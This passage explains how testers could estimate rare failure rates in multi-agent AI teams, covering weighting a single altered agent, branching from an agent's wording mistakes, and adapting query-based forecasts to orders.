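A simulated user's words add no factor to the formula, because they come from the same simulator whichever model is answering. In a team, the environment and any unaltered agents would add none either. The testers could therefore keep the weights under control by altering only the buyer, and only for the 50 or so tokens in which it decides whether to pay. With the differences assumed above, 100,000 samples would still be worth about 60,000. However, failures that begin anywhere else would stay as rare as before, so the testers would probably miss them.

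Teams also blur the distinction between unusual inputs and unusual outputs, because one agent's output is another's input. Suppose the scout writes "confirms" instead of "expects" in one message out of 1,000, and the team fails after one in ten of these mistakes. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but testers who know about this mistake can measure how often it happens and how often it leads to failure separately. Ten thousand messages from the scout would contain about ten mistakes, and 100 continuations from those mistakes would produce about ten failures. Reaching the same accuracy with complete runs would take about 50,000 of them. The continuations have to start from the whole state of the run, since whatever led the scout to make the mistake may also affect what happens next.

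Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't use weights, so they may be easier to carry over. Each order would replace a query, and its failure rate would replace the elicitation probability. Those failure rates would be hard to measure. Countless different conversations can lead to late chairs, so there is no fixed sentence whose probability testers could look up. Running 900 orders 100 times each, at about 100 model calls per run, would take about nine million calls. Testers could avoid many of these by stopping early on orders that clearly won't be among the ten worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest for queries. But if fewer than ten orders ever failed in 100 runs, testers wouldn't have enough points to fit the line.
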